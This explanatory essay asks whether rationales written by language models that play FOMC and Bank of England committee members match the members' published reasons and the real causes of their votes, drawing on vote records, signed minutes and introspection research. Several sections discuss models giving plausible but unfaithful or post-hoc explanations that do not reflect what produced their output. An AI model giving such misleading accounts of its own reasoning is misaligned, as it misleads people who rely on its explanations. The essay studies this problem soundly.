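# Do model-generated rationales match the reasons real decision makers give?

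## Three things a generated rationale can be checked against

Researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as stand-ins for survey respondents, legislators and central bankers. The model receives a description of a person and a situation and produces a decision, often with a rationale, which is a text that gives reasons for the decision. People also write rationales, such as court opinions and the notes central bankers publish after voting against colleagues. Where both kinds of text exist for the same decision, researchers can check whether the model's reasons match the person's.

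Committees that set interest rates suit this comparison because they decide often, vote by name and publish reasons. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) does this, with eight scheduled meetings a year and normally twelve voting members. On 10 December 2025 it lowered its target for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Federal Reserve (2025) listed nine votes for the cut and three against. Stephen Miran preferred a larger cut, while Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, and Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, preferred no change.

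Suppose a researcher gives a language model Schmid's biography, a few of his speeches and that week's economic data, and asks for a vote. The output is a vote to hold rates, with the reason "inflation is still too high". The researcher then needs a way to check whether this rationale is right.

That question may be about the model, the public record or Schmid himself, and a rationale can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two. The first check is whether the inflation figures led the model to "hold", or whether it would have cast the same vote whatever the figures were. The second is whether Schmid gave this reason for his vote. The third is whether this reason in fact moved him, whether or not he ever said so.

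### How a language model comes to play a committee member

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts its internal numbers until it can estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that estimate, each time using all the text so far as input. The prompt is the text a user or researcher supplies at the start. This process does not tie the output to one voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many different characters in the first phase of training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet in a chatbot. A prompt can make the model simulate a different character.

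In *FOMC In Silico*, the economists Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulate a whole committee. Each simulated member is a language model given a persona, which is the description and documents that specify which committee member to play. It receives a role description and career biography, a table of economic indicators, and recent context that includes the real member's own speeches and interviews. The persona for Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, specifies a "direct, aphoristic" speaking style and lists typical concerns. It also describes Warsh as an inflation hawk, someone inclined to keep rates high to fight inflation, who nonetheless thinks that conditions in April 2026 warrant cuts, and it supplies the grounds for cutting. The prompt therefore already contains much of the reasoning.

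*MiniFed* (2024), an earlier simulated committee, went further. Its role-play prompt casts the model as Jerome Powell, then the chair, at the May 2018 meeting. The prompt describes a preference for gradual rate increases and adds the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged." With that line in the prompt, the economic reasons the model then writes may have had no influence on a vote to hold.

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, rely more on documents. They split 883 public documents into 24,333 short statements, each tied to one member. A biography serves as the standing instruction, and for every question the software adds to the prompt the few statements by that member that are closest in meaning to the question. These statements make the answers much more distinctive. With the biography alone, a classifier traced an answer to the right one of 17 personas 13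 per cent of the time on average, against 6 per cent by chance. With three statements per question, it did so 48 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the answers reflect individual character, but it does not show whether the reasons in them are the ones the member gave for any particular vote.

A model can also write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Here the order of writing matters, since each word depends on the words before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two basic arrangements. Write x for the prompt, y for the decision and z for the rationale, and read p(y | x) as the probability of the decision given the prompt. In the predict-then-explain arrangement the model draws the decision first and the rationale second:

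y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

In explain-then-predict the rationale comes first and feeds into the decision:

z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | x, z)

In predict-then-explain, the model writes the rationale after the decision, so the text cannot have influenced it. The considerations named in the rationale might still have influenced the decision, if the model's computation used them beforehand. In explain-then-predict, the text can influence the decision, but the prompt alone may already have effectively determined the answer. Kazinnik and Sinclair use both orders in one simulation. For each member's opening view, they prompt the model for a recommended rate, then at least 200 words of reasoning, then a confidence score and the three most important factors. In the committee discussion that follows, the speech comes first and the preferred rate last, although the prompt may already contain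 the member's starting position.

### Faithfulness to the model

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Researchers had often confused the two. Faithfulness in this sense concerns only the model, so "faithfulness to the model" is the safer term when a real person's reasons are also being discussed.

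A rationale can read like a human explanation without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component is trained on human-written explanations to produce similar text, and nothing guarantees that this text reflects how the decision was made. The reverse is also possible. If the simulated Schmid voted to hold only because the word "hold" appeared often in the prompt, a rationale that reported this would be perfectly faithful, but no economist would accept it as an argument.

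Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a model can report how it reached an answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they argue that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answers, by predicting text, and has no separate access to information about how an earlier answer arose.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They rule out comparison with human-provided correct answers for a similar reason. So if a former central banker finds the simulated Schmid's reasoning sound, or if it resembles the real Schmid's statement, neither fact is evidence of whether inflation produced the model's vote. To find out, a researcher has to change the model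 or its input, for example by lowering the inflation figure in the prompt and seeing whether the vote changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because any readable explanation simplifies the computation behind it.

### Agreement with stated reasons

Stated reasons are those a human decision maker put on record for a decision. A model's rationale agrees with stated reasons to the extent that it includes them, with the same direction and weight. For the December vote, one of the imagined model's reasons matches a stated reason almost word for word. Two days after the meeting, Schmid (2025) wrote that "Inflation remains too high".

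A generated rationale that cites only inflation matches only one of the three reasons Schmid (2026) gave in January, in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, for his votes to hold rates in October and December. He thought inflation was too high. He also thought cutting rates could worsen inflation more than it helped employment, partly because he attributed the strains in the labour market mostly to technology and immigration policy, which lower rates would not fix. Finally, the current rate did not seem to him to be restraining the economy much.

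A generated rationale can also be checked for whether it gives each reason the same weight as the decision maker did. In *Statement from Chicago Fed President Austan Goolsbee on FOMC Dissent*, Goolsbee (2025) mentioned inflation, which had been above target for four and a half years, but mainly argued for patience because official data had been missing, more would arrive early in the new year, and waiting carried little extra risk. If a model simulating Goolsbee gave "inflation is still too high" as its rationale, it would match something Goolsbee wrote but miss the main reason for the dissent.

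A rationale can name the right topic but get the direction of the argument wrong. In July 2026 the committee voted 9–3 to leave rates unchanged. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight*, reported that Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan dissented in favour of a quarter-point increase. Hammack argued that high inflation becomes harder and costlier to bring down the longer it lasts, according to CNA's *US Fed dissenters call for rate hikes over sustained inflation* (2026). High inflation had been a reason to hold rates in December, but these three members treated it as a reason to raise them in July. A comparison that records only whether a rationale mentions inflation would treat the two arguments as the same.

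Much of the literature would call all this plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that most studies measure plausibility either by asking people for ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with a human one. They object that using a single human reference penalises other explanations that are just as valid. This objection is sound for tasks such as labelling hate speech, where annotators can reasonably differ, but it is much weaker when the question is why a named person voted as they did. Missing data was a respectable reason to hold in December, but it was Goolsbee's reason far more than Schmid's.

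### What moved the person

The actual causes of a decision are whatever led to it, whether or not anyone stated them. Schmid's published reasons are probably the best evidence outsiders have about the causes of his vote, but they may differ from those causes. To infer a real member's motives from a model's rationale, we need to show that the rationale agrees with what the member said, and that what the member said accurately describes what moved them. Agreement with the record supports only the first of these.

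Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that even a reasoning trace that accurately reports the model's own computation need not correspond to whatever produced the human decision. A model and a person can reach "hold" through different processes, so an accurate description of the model's process does not establish how the person decided.

Both people and models can engage in post-hoc rationalisation, which means giving reasons for a decision that something else settled. Whether reasons are a rationalisation doesn't depend on when they were written. Schmid published his reasons after the vote, as dissenters usually do, but they may be exactly what he weighed beforehand. A model can write its reasons first and still be rationalising if a line in the prompt had already fixed the answer. Even true and sensible reasons are a rationalisation if they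 didn't determine the decision.

The following cases are invented, except that the reasons assigned to Schmid and Goolsbee are ones they published.

| Case | Faithful to the model? | Agrees with stated reasons? | Names what moved the member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated Schmid cites inflation, and its vote changes when the researcher lowers the inflation figure | Yes | In part: one of three factors | Likely, if Schmid's own account is accurate |
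| The prompt dictates a vote to hold, and the model repeats a line on inflation from one of Schmid's speeches | No | In part, as above | Likely, on the same condition |
| A note about missing data tips the simulated Schmid's vote, and the rationale cites missing data | Yes | No: this was Goolsbee's main reason | Nothing on record suggests it |
| A fictional member cites inflation in public but votes out of loyalty to the chair. The model votes on the inflation figure, and its rationale cites loyalty | No | No | Yes |
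| The rationale cites strain at small banks, which affected neither the model's vote nor the member's | No | No | No, though a reader may find it convincing |

Published claims sometimes mix these three checks. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its simulated committee predicted decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75 per cent accuracy while "offering transparent reasoning aligned with real FOMC communications". The accuracy figure concerns decisions, "aligned" is a claim about the record, and "transparent" suggests that readers can see how the model reached its vote. Each claim needs its own evidence, because high accuracy does not establish the other two.

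### Who needs which answer

Forecasters mostly want to predict the committee's next move. Helm and Dassori point out that surprises in the committee's decisions move asset prices sharply, so an accurate prediction has value even if the reasons given for it are nonsense. Reasons start to matter when conditions change. In December Schmid and Goolsbee cast the same vote, but Goolsbee had supported the two previous cuts and expected that rates could fall significantly over the next year, while Schmid said in January that he saw little reason to lower them further. A model that attributed Goolsbee's reason to Schmid would have been right about his vote in December but could easily go wrong once the missing data came in. Forecasters would ideally know the actual cause of each vote, and the stated reasons are the nearest available substitute.

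Researchers who run policy experiments on simulated committees depend more heavily on faithfulness to the model. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested what happens when a President demands a rate cut of 100 basis points (one percentage point). They compared runs in which only the chair knew of the demand with runs in which every member did. Public knowledge of the demand lowered the committee's chosen rate by 9.7 basis points on average, though it carried no new economic information. The comparison is good evidence that the public demand affected the simulation. If a simulated member's rationale in those runs mentioned only inflation and jobs, it would omit this influence and mislead anyone who used it to explain the lower rate. Applying the result to the real FOMC also requires assuming that public pressure affects real members in a similar way, which no rationale written by the model can establish.

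Some people rely on a model to explain someone else's decision, such as a reporter who asks a chatbot why Schmid dissented. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. The judge needs the explanation to be faithful to the model, and a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. That kind of faithfulness is of little use to the reporter, because an account of how the model reached its answer would not show whether Schmid ever gave the reason in question. The reporter risks attributing to a real person a reason he never gave. Schmid's own statement is short and public, so the reporter can easily check it. The vote record names the nine members who voted with the majority that day but doesn't give their individual reasons, so the reporter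 would have to look elsewhere for those.

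## What rate-setting committees put on record as their reasons

Some of the reasons of the nine FOMC members who voted for the December 2025 cut are already public in speeches, but others will not be public for years. How well a researcher can check a simulated member against the real one depends on the committee, the member's vote and how long ago the meeting took place. Checking is much easier for the Bank of England than for the Federal Reserve, because since autumn 2025 the Bank has given every member space to explain every vote.

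### Who votes at the FOMC, and how a meeting runs

The Federal Reserve's seven governors and the president of the New York Fed, one of twelve regional banks, vote at every meeting. The presidents of the other eleven banks share four votes, which rotate each January. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee January 27–28, 2026* (2026) lists the presidents of the Philadelphia, Cleveland, Dallas and Minneapolis banks as holding those votes for 2026. Schmid and Goolsbee therefore lost their votes a few weeks after dissenting. Presidents without a vote still attend and speak, so a researcher can compare a simulated Schmid's reasons in 2026 with the real Schmid's speeches, but the real Schmid has no vote that year to compare.

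At the January meeting, the manager of the Fed's market operations reported on financial markets. Staff economists then reviewed the economy and presented their forecast, and the governors and presidents gave their views. Kazinnik and Sinclair note that members bring prepared statements to this part of the meeting, so some of their reasoning is written down before the discussion starts. The chair then opens the floor for debate, and the committee votes, though dissents are fairly rare.

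### What the FOMC publishes

Each meeting leaves several records, which differ in how soon they appear and in whose reasons they contain.

| Record | Who writes or speaks it | When it appears | Whose reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Chair and staff draft it, and the committee votes on it | 2 pm on the last day | The committee's |
| Press conference | The chair | Half an hour later | The committee's, as the chair describes them, with some of the chair's own |
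| Dissenter's statement | The dissenter | Usually within days | One person's |
| Speech | One governor or president | Between meetings | One person's |
| Minutes | Staff | Three weeks after the decision | Those of unnamed participants |
| Transcript | Staff, from what participants said | After about five years | Each speaker's, by name |

The times of day come from Cooper (2026), in *MNI Fed Preview*, a guide for investors to the January meeting.

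The Fed issued its first post-meeting statement on 4 February 1994 (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). The statement is short and must be acceptable to a majority. At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June 2026, the committee cut it to 132 words, from 341 in April (Rugaber, 2026). The statement names the dissenters and the rate each preferred, but it is too short to include the separate reasoning of twelve people.

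Press conferences add detail, but only from the chair, and it can be hard to tell whether the chair is giving the committee's view or a personal one. The conferences may also become less frequent. *Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces* (Cortright, 2026) reports that in June, Warsh would not commit to holding one after each meeting.

The minutes cover many more topics, but they attribute views to "some participants", "several participants" or "a few participants". A researcher can use them to check whether anyone at the meeting raised an argument, but not whether Schmid did. "Participants" also includes the presidents who had no vote. The minutes are more useful for establishing what the members knew, since the Federal Reserve limits the minutes' description of the economy to information that was available at the meeting.

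Only dissenters' statements and speeches give one named person's reasons soon after a vote. The statements are easier to use because each concerns a single decision. Schmid's January speech covered two votes, and a reader cannot always tell which reason applied to which vote. Members of the majority seldom publish statements about their votes, so a test that relied on such statements would mostly measure how well models imitate dissenters.

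### Which meetings have a public transcript

Transcripts fill that gap. Rugaber notes that the Fed began to release them under pressure from Congress when Alan Greenspan was chair. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) quotes from the meeting on 15 March 2020, when the committee cut its target to near zero. The vice chair, Richard Clarida, told colleagues that the effects of the pandemic "are striking a painful blow to the economy". Clarida voted with the majority and so had no dissent to explain, but the transcript still records his argument under his name.

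The Fed releases meeting transcripts one calendar year at a time. The 2020 transcripts came out in January 2026, and the 2021 set should follow in early 2027. As of December 2026, researchers can compare a simulated meeting with what members said at the real one only if it took place in 2020 or earlier.

The Federal Reserve has published a transcript of the May 2018 meeting that *MiniFed* simulated. It has also published transcripts of most of the 218 meetings, from 2000 to June 2026, on which Kazinnik and Sinclair ran their simulation. Its *Meeting calendars and information* lists 44 scheduled meetings from January 2021 to June 2026, which don't have transcripts yet. About 174 of the 218 meetings, or four in five, therefore have one. No transcripts are available yet for the 2023 and 2024 decisions behind *FedSight AI*'s accuracy figure. If the Fed keeps to the same delay, the transcript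 of the meeting at which Schmid and Goolsbee dissented will appear in early 2031.

The delay can let researchers test a model against transcripts that were not in its training text. The training text of the model that Kazinnik and Sinclair used ends in October 2023, so it may well include the results of every vote up to 2020. But on the usual timetable the transcripts for 2018, 2019 and 2020 came out later, between January 2024 and January 2026. For this model, those three years are probably the best place to check generated reasons against transcripts. Models with more recent training data lose some or all of that advantage.

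### The Bank of England's signed paragraphs

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, Britain's main policy interest rate. A 1998 Act makes the Bank responsible for meeting an inflation target that the government chooses, currently 2 per cent. The committee has nine voting members: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four external members. A Treasury representative also attends.

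Members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee discuss the economy and their strategy, and then the chair puts a proposition to the vote, such as "Bank Rate should be maintained at 3.75%". Those who vote against it state the rate they would prefer. The Bank publishes a summary and the minutes together soon after the meeting. *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2025) came out on 18 December 2025, one day after that meeting ended.

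The summary gives the committee's collective view. In the body of the minutes, the discussion section refers to "some members" and "other members", much as the Fed's minutes do, while the section on the decision names members and groups those with similar views. Members then "set out the rationale underpinning their individual votes" in individual first-person paragraphs of about 200 words each.

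Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026) that these paragraphs began in autumn 2025 as part of the Bank's response to a review of its forecasting and communication by Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair. Bernanke had found that the central role of a single forecast in the British system made strategy and communication harder. The Bank shortened its summary and gave members space in the minutes to describe their own views and say which staff analysis had informed them.

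Nine members voting eight times a year produce 72 such paragraphs. The Bank still publishes them. After the November 2026 decision, Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) noted that the individual statements differed on what should happen next.

### The 5–4 vote of February 2026

At the meeting that ended on 4 February 2026, the committee voted 5–4 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75 per cent. Inflation had been 3.4 per cent in December, and the Bank expected it to fall to around 2 per cent from April, mainly because of energy prices, including the effect of measures in the government's budget. Members disagreed about what would happen next. Lower inflation might lead workers and firms to settle for smaller rises in pay and prices, or pay and prices might keep growing too fast after the one-off effects had passed, which the committee calls inflation persistence. Some members worried more that weak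 spending would push inflation below the target.

The table condenses the nine paragraphs of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026). A neutral rate neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and slack is unused capacity, such as people who want work but cannot find it.

| Member | Vote | Main reasons in the signed paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Bailey (governor) | Hold | The risk of persistence is shrinking and there is room to cut, but it is unclear how soon lower inflation will reduce pay settlements |
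| Megan Greene | Hold | Expected wage growth, firms' price plans and households' inflation expectations are all too high, and current rates restrain the economy little |
| Clare Lombardelli | Hold | Wage growth may not slow enough, and having to reverse a cut would damage credibility |
| Catherine Mann | Hold | The time for a cut is closer, but one-off policies account for half of the expected fall in inflation |
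| Huw Pill | Hold | Changes in wage bargaining and productivity keep inflation up, and earlier cuts came too fast |
| Sarah Breeden | Cut | New staff analysis makes persistence less likely, and a cut would insure against weak demand |
| Swati Dhingra | Cut | With demand for labour weak, keeping rates too high is the costlier mistake |
| Dave Ramsden | Cut | The risks to inflation now point downwards, and Bank Rate is above an estimated neutral rate of about 3 per cent |
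| Alan Taylor | Cut | A year of forecast revisions towards lower inflation and more slack is the opposite of what persistence would produce |

Bailey and Pill both voted to hold rates, but for very different reasons. Pill thought policy had been "overly accommodative", meaning too loose, ever since the Bank began cutting in August 2024. Bailey saw "scope for some further easing of policy" and promised to ask at each coming meeting whether a cut was justified. The minutes split the five who voted to hold into two groups. Greene, Lombardelli and Pill wanted a longer period of high rates to deal with persistent inflation, while Bailey and Mann were more confident that this risk would fade but did not think the evidence was strong enough yet. If a simulated Bailey voted to hold because inflation was proving stubborn, its vote would match his but its reason would be closer to Pill's.

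Bailey was closer to Breeden, who voted to cut. Both judged that the risk of persistent inflation had fallen, and both were unsure about the economy's capacity to grow. Breeden called the decision "finely balanced" and chose to guard against weak demand, while Bailey chose to wait.

Members also drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Seven of the nine cited Box B, a staff analysis that found little sign of structural change in how firms and workers bargain over pay. Breeden, Dhingra and Ramsden took this as a reason to worry less about inflation. Pill called the work "careful and important" but continued to blame structural change for the slow fall in inflation. A model-generated rationale that cited Box B as reassurance for Pill would misstate his argument, even though he cited the analysis himself.

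The votes were easy to predict. In December the committee had voted 5–4 to cut, and in February every member except Bailey repeated their December vote. His switch changed the outcome. A forecaster who assumed that everyone would repeat their last vote would have predicted eight of the nine votes correctly without understanding anyone's reasons.

The reasons changed more than the votes did. In December the minutes put Mann with Greene, Lombardelli and Pill, in a group that gave greater weight to inflation persistence. By February Mann was voting the same way but was aligned with Bailey and looking ahead to a cut. A simulation that repeated Mann's December reasons in February would have been out of date, and comparing votes alone would not have revealed the error.

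### Annual reports as second accounts of the same votes

MPC members also explain their past votes in reports to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of members of Parliament that scrutinises the Bank. A researcher can therefore compare two accounts of one decision by the same person.

Greene's *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026) described the February vote nine days after the meeting. The main reasons in both texts match closely. Both give the same three grounds for worrying that inflation will persist, in the same order: indicators of future wage growth, firms' expectations for their own prices, and households' inflation expectations. Both also argue that cutting rates too far would be a worse mistake than cutting too little. The report explains that argument more fully: if inflation persisted after further cuts, the Bank might have to raise rates, and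 after almost five years of above-target inflation, a rise might not do much to steady expectations.

One reason Greene gave in the signed paragraph was doubt that productivity would improve as the forecast assumed. The report mentions this doubt only in a parenthesis in a later passage on the outlook, not in its account of the February vote.

Taylor (2026) wrote *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* almost seven months after the vote. By then a conflict in the Gulf had pushed up energy prices, and Taylor had stopped voting for cuts. There is no sign that this changed Taylor's explanation of the February vote. The report repeats the argument from forecast revisions nearly word for word and gives the same neutral rate of 3 per cent.

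Taylor's report also gives three reasons that his signed paragraph lacks: households might go on saving more than the Bank expected, unemployment might rise further than forecast, and waiting too long might force a sharper change in rates later. All three appear in similar words in the February minutes, in passages about what "most members" or "other members" thought. Taylor may have held these views in February and left them out for lack of space, or he may have taken them from the minutes when writing the report. In either case, a simulated Taylor that mentioned household saving would match the August report but not the February paragraph.

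Pill's report, which has the same date as Greene's, is harder to match to a single vote because it explains about eighteen months of policy together. It also describes Box B differently from the minutes, where Pill had stressed structural change "notwithstanding" the conclusions of that analysis. In the report, Pill wrote that the analysis "goes some way in corroborating" the view that the economy had become more prone to inflation. These positions are compatible, since someone can accept an analysis's findings and reject its conclusion. But a person coding the two texts could easily record Box B as evidence against Pill's view in the minutes and for it in the report.

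Pairs like these give a benchmark for scoring models. If only one of Greene's two accounts, written nine days apart, mentions productivity, it would be unreasonable to mark a simulated Greene down heavily for leaving it out. The benchmark probably overstates how consistent members are, because they can reread their paragraph before they write to Parliament.

### Strengths and weaknesses as a test case

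The members of each committee decide often, vote by name and work from largely the same data. All nine paragraphs in February cited at least one piece of staff analysis, so they differed mostly in how members weighed the evidence, though each member also gets some separate information from visits to businesses around the country.

The British decisions of 2026 were also unusually varied. In June the committee voted 7–2 to hold, and this time the two dissenters, Greene and Pill, wanted a rise. The Miami Herald's *QUOTES-Bank of England policymakers set out views on rates outlook* (2026) collected extracts from that meeting's paragraphs. Taylor and Mann both voted to hold, but Taylor thought lower rates might be preferable if the conflict eased, while Mann argued that there was time to wait because a forceful rise works quickly. In September three members backed a rise and six opposed it. Popowicz's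 *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (2026) reported that the November vote was 8–1 for an increase to 4 per cent, and that the one dissenter, Mann, wanted a larger increase. A persona that always argued for caution, or always for cuts, would have got at least one of these decisions wrong.

The texts are imperfect evidence of members' reasons. Members write for publication, knowing that investors will study their wording, so they may not be candid. They also share a vocabulary, even when they vote differently. Five of the nine February paragraphs use the phrase "target-consistent" about wages, three from members who voted to hold and two from members who voted to cut. A model that has learned this vocabulary will overlap in wording with members on both sides, whatever it argues.

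The sample is also small. The 72 paragraphs a year are not independent cases, since members hear one another's arguments and respond to the same news. *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* (Gerlach, 2026) describes Warsh's plan for the Fed to set rates less often: it met eight times in 2026, but would hold only seven such meetings in 2027 and six the year after. The law requires only four meetings a year, and Gerlach does not rule out further cuts. Researchers who want decisions that a model cannot have seen in training have to wait for new ones, and at six a year, collecting fifty would take more than eight years.

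## How far stated reasons are the real reasons

Suppose a simulated Megan Greene votes to hold Bank Rate and gives the same reasons as the real Greene's signed paragraph. The match shows what influenced the real Greene's vote only if that paragraph is accurate. Greene may not know everything that shaped the vote, or may know and leave part of it out. Psychologists have studied self-knowledge for fifty years, mostly with students and shoppers. Most of the evidence on candour comes from economists' studies of the Fed's transcripts.

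### Misreporting what influenced a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many psychology experiments and added several small ones of their own. In one, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

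In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

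People also credited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact on readers, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

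Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own actions by judging what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, without consulting any memory of the process. The best support for this is that people who had not taken part in the experiments, when given descriptions of some of them, made predictions that closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports.

On this account, people are often right about their reasons because plausible causes are often the actual ones. Central bankers might be right more often than stocking buyers, since their profession has an explicit theory of what should influence a vote. But a central banker who relied on that theory to explain a vote would cite inflation and wages even if something else had decided it.

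Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The influences they manipulated may also have been only part of the cause, so people who named something else could have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that readers who use the stocking study to discredit introspection have misidentified what introspection is about. This objection has some merit, because a shopper can report what they noticed while choosing, but the advantage of the right-hand pair is a pattern across 52 people, which none of them could have found by introspection.

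### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study shows that the group was wrong, but not which individuals were. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a card trick used to catch individual errors. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards, handed the person the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

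Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they identified afterwards are included. In many of the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had, which could not have been a reason for the original choice. Others cited a feature of the face they had really chosen, so part of the true reason sometimes remained in the explanation. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones. Of the participants who noticed no swaps, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed one. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

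Confidence and detail are weak evidence that an explanation is true, whether it is a central banker's statement or a model's rationale.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) noted in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that later experiments have found choice blindness in other settings. Detection rates vary widely, however. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 107 of 264 manipulations (40.5 per cent). In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, they detected 18.9 per cent of manipulations immediately and 60.9 per cent at some point.

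The gap between those last two figures suggests that people may notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer versions of the experiment. The researchers measured pupil size, which increases with surprise, and later asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Pupils widened on swapped trials even when participants said nothing. The researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the swaps they failed to report.

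That average combines 83 per cent for colour photographs with 29 per cent for black-and-white faces, the kind of picture used in the original study. It may therefore overstate how far the criticism applies to the 2005 result. However, unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so the later test could have missed some swaps that people did notice. Grassi and colleagues also accept that people may have different motives for staying silent when a person, rather than a computer, hands them the wrong picture.

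People who notice a swap without reporting it know their own choices better than their answers suggest, but their stated reasons are still unreliable. Ten participants in the colour-photograph experiment never reported a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen but explained the other picture because they thought the task required it.

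### When people can report their reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, responded to Nisbett and Wilson by working out when people's reports of their own thinking are reliable. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to if it is still in short-term memory, or if a specific question helps them retrieve it. Reports are most accurate when people describe one particular occasion, either during the task or right after it. They become less accurate when the question comes late, covers many occasions, or concerns something people never attended to, and people then fill the gaps by inference.

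According to Ericsson and Simon, the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly broke these conditions. Some researchers had asked people why they behaved differently from another group, or how they would have reacted in different circumstances, which people could not have answered from memory. Where the conditions held, what people said closely matched what they did. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card and then did so on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often leave things out, and they repeat an older warning that a report is reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

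In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested choices closer to a rate decision, because people had to weigh several considerations. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, with nine attributes for each option, such as size and kitchen quality for a home. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

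The correlation between the two sets of weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would mean that the weights rose and fell exactly together. The researchers had asked 147 decision scientists and other experts to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44. Many participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without these participants (0.75 and 0.82).

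Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of one participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but the observers still estimated the weights less accurately than the participants did. This is good evidence against the view that people know no more about their own choices than an informed outsider. But only 35 to 47 per cent of participants correctly described the method they had used to turn the weights into a choice. Participants could also see all nine attributes, so the result does not extend to influences that people never thought to consider, like position in the stocking study.

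Rate-setters meet some of Ericsson and Simon's conditions because they attend to explicit data, argue in words, and often explain one vote at a time. The Bank of England's signed paragraphs each explain a single vote, which makes them better evidence in that respect than a report to Parliament that covers many. The Fed's transcripts have the further advantage that members give their reasons before they vote. But all of these people are speaking to colleagues, investors or politicians, so they have reasons to choose their words carefully rather than simply think aloud.

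### Disagreement that the votes hide

At the Fed, a vote can be a poor guide to what a member wanted. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025), in *Policy by Committee*, studied 365 meetings from April 1976 to December 2019. They used a language model to extract every policy-relevant argument from the transcripts and checked the results against human coders. The dissent rate was only 6.9 per cent, but lasting differences between members explained 20 to 44 per cent of the variation in their one-year-ahead forecasts, after allowing for changes over time that affected everyone.

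Private information does not seem to explain much of the members' disagreement. About 82 per cent of arguments cited either public sources, such as government statistics, or the Fed's own staff analysis. Most of the disagreement (78 per cent) came from members interpreting the same topics differently, and much less came from members choosing different topics to discuss.

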